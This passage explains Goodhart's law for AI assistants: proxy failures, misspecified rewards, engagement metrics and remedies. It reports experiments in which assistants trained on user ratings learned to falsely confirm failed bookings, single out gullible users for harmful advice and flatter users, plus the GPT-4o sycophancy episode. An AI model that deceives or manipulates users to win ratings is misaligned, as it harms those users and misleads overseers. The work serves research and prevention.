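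A developer can test for causal failure by emptying the inboxes of a random half of the volunteers and asking everyone about stress a week later. If the correlation in the survey came from workload, the two halves will report similar levels of stress.

### Adversarial failure: somebody else reacts

The goal statement for the inbox was to keep anything with a date on it. Once newsletter writers learn this, they will put "Reply by Friday" in their subject lines. Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure adversarial when another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The agent can do this by making noise worse, pushing the measure to extremes or tampering with causes, so adversarial failures overlap with the other kinds.

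One variety is named after a story about colonial India, in which British officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In this variety, the incentive itself creates the behaviour. If a developer gives an inbox assistant a point for every deadline it saves the user from missing, the assistant can earn more points by writing to senders and proposing deadlines. Another example is an assistant that learns to manipulate the users who rate it.

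*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure hardly seems to be what Goodhart had in mind. Both complaints have some force, since Goodhart was writing about pressure from a central bank, not about chance. The adversarial category is still useful to developers, because a fix that would work for other kinds of failure may only prompt a new reaction here. For example, if the assistant learns to distrust "Reply by Friday" in newsletters, the senders will switch to different wording.

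Adversarial failure tends to appear after the rule becomes known, among those who gain from it. If the share of newsletters with deadlines doubles in the month after launch while the share of personal mail with deadlines stays the same, the newsletter senders have probably adapted to the rule.

### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

A measure can be free of noise and still leave out part of the goal. Suppose an assistant has 10 units of effort to divide between speed x and care y, so that x + y = 10, and the user's utility is ln x + ln y. Each extra unit of speed or care is worth less than the one before, and no amount of speed makes up for a complete lack of care. The developer can easily time the assistant but has no way to measure care, so the developer rewards speed alone.

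| Speed x (the proxy) | Care y | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the assistant starts out slow, rewarding speed helps the user until x reaches 5. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, and utility can fall without limit as care approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes that the user cares about, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase without limit, and each has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The assistant keeps improving the proxy through small changes until the proxy reaches its maximum or gets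 arbitrarily close to it.

They first show that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the assistant could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy's value, so the process would not yet have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Pick any level of utility, however low. The assistant will eventually push the user to that level or below it if two things hold:

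1. For every level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and give the user at least u form a closed and bounded set, which mathematicians call compact. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the user.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on the level chosen.

The compactness condition is also necessary. Where it fails, an assistant could maximise some incomplete proxy while repeatedly returning the user to an acceptable level of utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a test that is easier to apply, based on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. Compactness follows if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, and if an extra unit of any attribute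 always uses at least some fixed amount of resource. In the example the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y. At x = 9, moving a little effort from speed to care would gain nine times as much utility as it lost.

The second condition is the practical one. If other software forces the assistant to spend at least 1 unit on care, speed stops rising at 9 and utility stops falling at 2.20, whatever the developer rewards. This limits the user's loss, though 2.20 is still worse than the 2.77 the user had at x = 2.

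Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy is revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises, levels off and then drops. Every other pair of attributes also eventually leads to a loss. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited evaluation must put too little effort into any dimension of quality the evaluation leaves out.

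These results look much more pessimistic than the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, in which harder optimisation usually did no harm. They differ because the theorem assumes that the proxy leaves out an attribute entirely, that this attribute can fall a long way, and that the assistant never stops optimising.

### Two remedies and what they require

One solution is to base the reward on the full state of the world, so that the assistant has to keep every attribute the proxy doesn't mention at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the user. Suppose the inbox assistant starts with speed x = 2 and care y = 5, leaving 3 units of effort idle. If it must hold care at 5, it can raise speed only to 5, and the user's utility rises from 2.30 to 3.22. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to build, because the assistant would have to avoid disturbing a large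 and mostly unknown set of things.

The other remedy is for a person to review the results at regular intervals and either give the assistant a new proxy or switch it off. This isn't enough by itself, because an assistant could sacrifice a lot of care for slightly more speed before the next review. The safest policy with such an assistant is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the assistant doesn't waste resources. Under that assumption, if each proxy names the attributes with the highest sensitivities, a small enough step is sure to help the user.

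In the example, at x = 2 speed has a sensitivity of 1/2 and care of 1/8, so the developer rewards speed. If the next review comes when x is 4, utility is still rising. If it comes when x is 7, utility has passed its peak and fallen to 3.04, and the developer has to reward care for a while. The assistant must therefore change things slowly relative to how quickly people can react. The guarantee covers only improvement. To reach the best possible result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the remedies, rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes together while holding everything else constant.

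### Three kinds of error to check for

The theorem deals with omissions, but a proxy can also include the right things and handle them badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts proxy errors into three kinds, which can be used as a checklist.

| Kind of error | Example from traffic control | Example from the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The reward counts commuting time and acceleration but penalises acceleration too little | The score charges 5 minutes for a missed commitment instead of 60 |
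| Wrong concept | Average speed stands in for commuting time | The unread count stands in for having nothing urgent left to do |
| Wrong scope | The city monitors highways, so congestion moves to side streets | The developer counts complaints in the first 24 hours, but the missed dinner is next week |

They built nine faulty proxies in four simulations: traffic, a government's response to COVID, an insulin pump for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. They then trained policies of increasing size on each proxy. In five of the nine cases, the true reward dropped as the policies grew. This happened in one of the four cases with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with a wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the inbox example suggests why wrong weights might often do little harm. A charge of 5 minutes wrongly ranks assistant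 B (98 − 15 = 83) above assistant A (80). But an assistant that sorts perfectly still gets its best score, 95, by clearing the harmless messages and stopping, and the same is true for any charge above 1 minute.

In four of the five bad cases, the drop was sudden. In one simulation, cars merged onto a highway and the proxy was average speed. Smaller models merged their cars, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which raised the average speed by keeping highway traffic fast but left passengers stuck on the ramp. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have missed the problem.

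Pan and colleagues also found that most of the failing proxies were clearly positively correlated with the true reward early in training. The correlation was usually still positive, though lower, in the policies that did harm. A good correlation in a pilot study is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to optimise. They also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their behaviour with that of a trusted policy, but this worked only on some tasks, and each detector did little better than chance on at least one.

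In the insulin case, whether the proxy failed depends on whose goal counts. Larger models reduced the patient's medical risk, which the proxy measured, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had in mind a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. For a patient with good insurance, the same policy might be exactly right.

### How general is the law?

Goodhart's law is not a mathematical truth. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong separates two claims that people run together. The first, that maximising a proxy U serves the goal V less well than maximising V would, is trivially true. The second, that pushing U hard enough makes V fall, fails for some pairs, where the opposite happens. For any U and V where pushing U does eventually make V fall, we can define a new goal V′ = 2U − V. When V starts to fall, V′ rises more than twice as fast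 as U.

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* describes a factory that should produce nails but is measured by how many straight pieces of metal it makes. A powerful optimiser will produce a huge number of metal pieces and few nails. That result would be very good for someone whose goal was twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails.

Nobody has that goal, as commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out. One called it cheating to build the proxy into the goal, since people use proxies because they can't write the goal down. Another compared it to drawing the bullseye after firing. Armstrong answered that, once U is given, V′ is no harder to define than V. If we expect proxies to cause harm and not windfalls, we must already know something about human goals that makes us expect it, and that something needs explaining.

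The most useful reply came from a commenter who asked why we should expect a proxy and a goal to stay correlated when the proxy is optimized hard. For national income and human flourishing, their past correlation is about the only reason to expect one in extreme conditions. Physics ties an object's mass to its number of protons and neutrons, so increasing either one a lot still increases the other. Armstrong's own natural example, serving the worst-off person as a proxy for average welfare, also has an underlying reason. If the least satisfied user of an inbox assistant gives it 9 out of 10, the average rating can't be below 9. Even so, another commenter expected average welfare to fall if a society moved from giving the worst-off most of the weight to giving them all of it.

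Armstrong also argues that an agent could make use of merely expecting Goodhart's law to hold. An agent that thinks its proxy may err equally in either direction will maximise the proxy blindly. One that knows the maximum is worse than some default can rule out goals like 2U − V and act more cautiously. A commenter showed that an agent can know its proxy will fail somewhere without knowing where. Let utility be x + 2y with x + y ≤ 20, and let the proxy be x. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, utility rises from 22 to 30 as x grows to 10, then falls to 20 as x displaces y. If y were worth less than x, the agent should keep increasing x all the way to 20. With the original values but no spare resources at the start, it shouldn't increase x at all.

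### What exactly goes wrong

Philosophers have asked a related question about people who pursue step counts, test scores or citations. C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture and objects that simple metrics distort our values. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), agrees that something is wrong but finds this diagnosis incomplete, because a proxy leaves things out by definition and may still be the best available way to decide. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, starting from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

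Neth thinks their compactness condition is too weak in one way, because the omitted attributes may hit their minimum before things get bad, so it doesn't show that anyone will be harmed. It is also too strong in another way, because it excludes users for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can harm them too. Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum, so maximising the proxy never gives the best result. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every state that puts it at the minimum is worse than today. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the user worse off than doing nothing.

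In the speed-and-care example, again with at least 1 unit of care guaranteed, rewarding speed always ends at x = 9, with a utility of 2.20. That is 1.02 below the best possible 3.22, a shortfall that Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. The actual proxy loss compares the result with the starting point. A user who begins at x = 2 loses 0.58. One who begins at x = 0.5, with an assistant so careful that it clears hardly any mail, starts from 1.56 and gains 0.64. The same crude measure can therefore harm a user whose mail is in fair order and help one whose mail is piling up, so a developer needs to know which kind of user will get the product.

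Neth also notes that finding out and pursuing the true goal is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is smaller than the ideal loss. Neth's results, like the theorem, concern the long run and don't show when the proxy will fail. Neth doubts that revising the proxy fully solves the problem, because choosing the most sensitive attributes requires measuring all of them, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. This seems right about the mathematical guarantee, but in practice a developer can often tell that care has become the problem without being able to quantify it.

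### A review before launch

Before release, someone who did not choose the measure should review it against the goal statement. For example, the team might have chosen the share of archived messages that users retrieve within a week, where lower is better.

1. What does the measure omit? The reviewer checks each line of the goal statement against it. Retrievals reveal nothing about a message the user never knew existed, which is the costliest kind of mistake. They also ignore whether the assistant archived anything at all, so an assistant that does very little will score well. For each omission the reviewer asks how bad things could get if it fell to its minimum, and what would stop it. The checklist of weights, concept and scope belongs here, and a one-week window looks too short for a dinner next month.
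2. Who can influence it? The list should include the assistant, the developer, the users and outsiders. The assistant could hide the archive or archive only junk. The design team could move a button. Senders could write "Did you see my last message?" and prompt a retrieval. For each, the reviewer writes down what they would gain and how the change would look in the data.
3. Where did anyone validate it? The team may have compared retrievals with users' own judgements for 50 tidy volunteers, using a small model that archived 60 to 80 messages in every 100. That comparison doesn't cover a larger model that archives 97, or a user with 4,000 unread messages. If the team chose this version from among many, the reviewer also asks for its score on mail that played no part in the choice.

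The answers will usually lead to a second measure that covers the worst omission in the first. Here the team could search the archive for messages containing dates and ask a few volunteers which ones they would have wanted to see. The reviewer should also record the range of scores and the kinds of user that the validation covered, so that whoever runs the product can tell when it is operating outside them.

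## Learning from ratings, clicks and time spent

As people use an app, they produce data such as star ratings, clicks, minutes spent and how often they retrieve archived messages. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives three reasons developers want to train assistants on such signals. The feedback is free, so a company can keep retraining without hiring raters. Satisfied users tend to use a product more, which is good for the business. Training on feedback can also adapt an assistant to the tastes of the person giving it.

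User ratings mislead partly because people like to hear that they are right and often rate a reply before they see its consequences. Users also can't see everything an assistant did, especially when it uses tools, so they rate its account of the work. A few rate strategically, to push the model towards harmful behaviour. Hired raters share some of these weaknesses, but an assistant usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversations they rate, so an assistant could learn tricks that work on particular kinds of user.

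Clicks and minutes have an additional problem, because users don't mean them as judgements at all.

### When longer sessions mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. Kleinberg and his colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's own. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the model also fits an assistant that ends every answer by offering to go into something else.

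Suppose each exchange with this assistant is worth v on average to the reflective self while that self is interested. The user could get W by spending the same time on something else. After each exchange, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self finds the next offer tempting with probability p, and when it does, the user carries on without really deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content.

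A session then has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average, and each one gains the user v − W. In the second the reflective self has had enough, and temptation alone keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) exchanges, each of which wastes W. So

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the model gives these results:

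| Moreishness p | Average exchanges per session | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

As a developer makes the offers steadily more tempting, sessions double in length, and then users leave without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how tempting the offers are) changes, users always get no benefit at the point where sessions are longest. While users still get some benefit, the developer can make the offers slightly more tempting and lengthen sessions without driving users away, so session length peaks only when the benefit has fallen to zero.

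The developer could instead improve the answers so that the reflective self stays interested for longer. With q = 0.9 and no temptation, the average session again has 10 exchanges, but the benefit is 10. Someone who looks only at average session length can't tell this product from the one that is worth nothing to its users.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because tempting content may also be better. If v rises with temptation, say v = 2 + 0.8p, the benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. Sessions also get longer, so engagement is a good guide to benefit over this range. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, and it is again zero when sessions reach about 13.6 exchanges.

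The company in this model wants to make users happy. Its only mistake is to assume that what users do shows what they prefer, and a non-profit could make the same mistake. The model also simplifies by assuming that each item is independent of the last and that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Users who overestimated this would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off, so the developer wouldn't get even the late warning of people quitting.

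### Engagement compared with what people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether what people engage with on Twitter, now called X, differs from what they want to see. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and, for each one, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

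Overall, users said they preferred the algorithm's selection, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the newest ones by 0.18. The political tweets that the algorithm picked expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Twitter had found in internal trials that the same algorithm increased time spent on the site, even though it picked political tweets that users liked modestly less than the newest ones.

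Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference. This ranking showed less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from showing people fewer tweets by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preference is also a proxy, and here it favoured tweets that were comfortable to read. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without increasing people's exposure to their own side. These results come from a pool of about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get different results.

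A product can also change what its users want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulate a recommender whose suggestions x₁, x₂ and so on are simply numbers. The user has an original preference θ = 0.2, but every suggestion pulls the current preference towards what the user has already seen:

preference after t rounds = (αθ + x₁ + … + x_t) / (α + t)

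A user with a large α is hard to sway. In each round, the user says whether the suggested number should be higher or lower, and the recommender adjusts it by a step that shrinks over time. The score over 100 rounds rewards suggestions close to the user's current preference. The developer tries 100,000 step sizes on a test user with α = 50, but the people who will use the product have α = 5, so they are much easier to sway.

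The step size that did best in testing scored only 986 with the suggestible user, compared with 56,539 for the best available step size, even though scores with the two kinds of user had a correlation of 0.8, which most developers would find reassuring. The gap shouldn't be taken literally, because a few near hits decide the result. Under the scoring formula, one exact hit earns 100,000 points, more than the best total for all 100 rounds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as only suggestive. Their version of the true goal is also odd, because it rewards closeness to the preference that the recommender itself has shifted. A developer who cares about what users would endorse on reflection would also want to measure the distance from θ.

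### Training an assistant on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training an assistant directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been trained for safety. They trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from replies individually labeled good or bad. This suits thumbs data because users seldom rate two replies to the same message.

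In each round, the assistant talked to users played by a language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers trained the assistant on the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad ones, then repeated the process with the updated assistant until ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the assistant learned to do |
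|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Report a successful booking, or steer the user away from the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user to try it |
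| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion while asking | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

The booking setting is the most relevant to assistants that do office work, because it involves a common situation in which the user can't see whether a task succeeded. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted that the booking had failed. They gave a thumbs-up when it falsely said the flight was booked, because they couldn't tell otherwise. The assistant also learned subtler responses, such as asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or requesting more details as if the error had never happened.

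Not every user would reward bad advice in therapy-style talk, so the researchers made most of the simulated users rate sensibly and varied the share who would reward encouragement of a harmful habit. Even when that share was 2%, the assistant learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the researchers removed such descriptions.

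An assistant gets the highest average rating by treating the two groups differently. This also makes the problem hard to find, because an inspector who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none from these users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. They tested several versions of the veto, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Vetoes often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, a veto stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is arguably worse, because travellers will discover a false confirmation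 at the airport but may never suspect anything if they were talked out of the trip.

Standard tests didn't expose the trained models either. Their scores for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly differed from the original model's, and there was no difference when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the models still behaved badly in therapy-style conversations. When one model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who read the reasoning might have thought the advice was well meant.

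The experiment's main weakness is that language models played the users, so it shows what training does with such ratings but not how many real people would give them. In the advice setting, users who made the harmful choice then had a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The trained models were small even for 2024, although the largest, Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of real users rate this way. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. Stronger evidence about real users' ratings came later, some of it from a mistake by OpenAI.

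### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Some measure whether answers are correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and others measure whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends on how the signals are weighted, so adding one can change which reply scores highest even if the others stay the same.

Suppose a user announces a plan to quit their job tonight. In this invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the predicted ratings have the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.75 to 0.54. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.60. OpenAI's posts don't give the actual weights, but they describe the same mechanism. The company believes that the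 changes in the update, including the added thumbs data, together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days after finishing the rollout, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the previous version.

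The expert testers' earlier warning was vaguer than it may seem in hindsight. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company's own evaluations also looked good. But OpenAI gave more weight to a user trial that relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please raters would likely do well in such a trial even if it hadn't become more useful.

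OpenAI published two accounts within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The second was mostly about how OpenAI approves launches. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle changes. The second account doesn't repeat the promise about long-term satisfaction, and neither says that OpenAI will stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

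In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to the Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave. The section addresses emotional reliance, one of the risks OpenAI had named after the April update. It doesn't cover how much ratings count in training.

### What flattery does to the people who like it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether people in general prefer flattery and whether it harms them, neither of which one company's experience establishes.

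The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across the whole study, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Any disagreement with the community looks like leniency when posts are chosen this way, but 51% is still a high rate. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of those on average. The percentages leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the action.

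Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared sycophantic replies with critical ones. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant that researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant felt about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair.

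Using a neutral, machine-like tone did not protect people's judgement, since those replies influenced them as much as warm ones. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not help either. They trusted it less than one supposedly written by a person, but it affected their view of the dispute just as much.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore show that people prefer agreement to disapproval, but not that they would prefer flattery to a sympathetic reply that also explained how the other person might feel, which would be useful for developers to know. The participants were all in the United States, and the researchers recorded whether they intended to return, not whether they did.

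Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements, or let the assistant make personal decisions for them. Examples include an assistant agreeing that a user's colleagues are spying on them, or writing all of a user's messages to a romantic partner.

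Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a user could come away with badly distorted beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development. Anthropic stresses in its post on the study that AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

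The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that the harm had happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had sent a message written by the assistant and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Users who had come to believe something false gave more than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

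These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who leave ratings also aren't typical users. Sharma and colleagues accept that some users may have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant, in which case the ratings would be accurate. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make that explanation less likely for flattery, because they used random assignment and people preferred flattery whether or not they had sought it.

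Sharma and colleagues also examined a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, which was trained to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best reply from larger and larger samples. Increasing the sample size didn't much change how often the selected reply took over the user's judgement. A broader reward therefore seems to remove most of the incentive for such replies that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would create, but it doesn't discourage them.

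### Asking later

If people rate too early, a developer can ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products. The simulated customer couldn't see them and had to ask. Choosing a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. The cheapest suitable product scored 1, and suitable products that cost more scored less.

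A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. Buying a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant says that none has 8K, the customer buys nothing. If it falsely claims that the first one does, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The false claim therefore gets a higher rating than the honest answer if the customer rates the assistant immediately, but a lower one if the customer rates it after the television has arrived.

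When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to advise customers using immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of their choices fell below zero. The model learned to claim features that the products didn't have. When raters saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before giving their ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the trained model told customers that no product met their requirement. The researchers got similar results with restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a study with human participants, people who used the assistant trained on these later ratings also made better choices and were more satisfied.

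Simulating outcomes saves months of waiting, and no real customer has to buy a bad television. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the assistant gains nothing by overselling, because the simulation's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant can still learn to give bad advice from those errors, for example if the simulation makes one brand look better than it is.

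Hindsight feedback has the best experimental support of the remedies considered here, but the real conversations with Claude suggest it will miss harms that users don't recognise. Later ratings would pick up the harm when people regretted sending a message, since they rated those conversations poorly. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up, and asking them again in a month might not change their ratings. It might not change the rating of the traveller whom an assistant talked out of a trip, either.

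### Checking outcomes and testing for flattery

For some tasks, a developer can check the result instead of relying on opinions. A booking assistant's reward could depend on whether the airline has a reservation in the customer's name, so that a false confirmation would get no reward. The developer still has to define the outcome carefully, because an assistant rewarded for the share of attempted bookings that succeed can discourage difficult bookings, and one rewarded for the number of bookings can press people to travel. None of the experiments above trained an assistant on such a recorded outcome, so the case for doing so rests mainly on the failures of ratings. Outcome records also don't exist for much of what people ask, such as whether they should apologise to a sister.

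For conversations like that, a direct test for sycophancy is more practical. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require an audit before release, using measures like theirs. A developer could give the assistant the Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong and count how often it takes their side. The test should also include posts whose writers were in the right, because otherwise an assistant that criticises everybody would get a perfect score.

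In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, models that had learned to exploit a few users still passed standard tests, which is a reason not to rely on a general test. A better test would send the same message twice, once with the profile of an independent person and once with the profile of someone who trusts the assistant completely, and compare the replies. The prompts should also resemble the conversations used in training, since that is where the assistant would have learned to exploit users. Even a good test only detects the problem, so someone must also be willing to delay a launch if the test finds it.

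### Reading feedback without training on it

Developers can also keep collecting ratings but use them only to find faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a person who reads the conversation can often work out what. If the ratings never enter training, the assistant has no incentive to earn them. The study of Claude conversations used ratings this way, to learn what users like and where that might be a problem. It shows that ratings can reveal faults, but no trial has compared an assistant improved this way with one trained directly on the ratings.

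Two mistakes would undo the benefit. The first is to keep ratings out of training but then choose between finished versions by their average rating. This brings back some of the same pressure, as OpenAI's user trial did. The second is to read only the complaints. Users gave a thumbs-up to the false booking confirmations, and people who had formed new false beliefs were among the most satisfied users of Claude. A team should therefore also read a random sample of praised conversations, with extra ones about relationships and health, where problems are more common.

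For the inbox assistant, the timing of ratings matters as much as the selection. A user who gives five stars on Monday for an empty inbox doesn't yet know that the assistant archived an invitation to Thursday's dinner. On Friday, the team should sample Monday's five-star sessions, with the users' permission, and search the archived mail for dates that have passed.

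## Limiting how hard the measure is pursued

The theorem about omitted attributes assumed an assistant that never stops optimising its proxy. In practice, the developer decides how long to train, how many variants to compare and how far the assistant may move from its earlier behaviour. Optimising less gives a somewhat lower proxy score, but it can leave the user better off.

### The true score rises, then falls

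*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out completely, in which an assistant has three possible replies to a prompt.

| Reply | Share under the base policy | Chance that it is acceptable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

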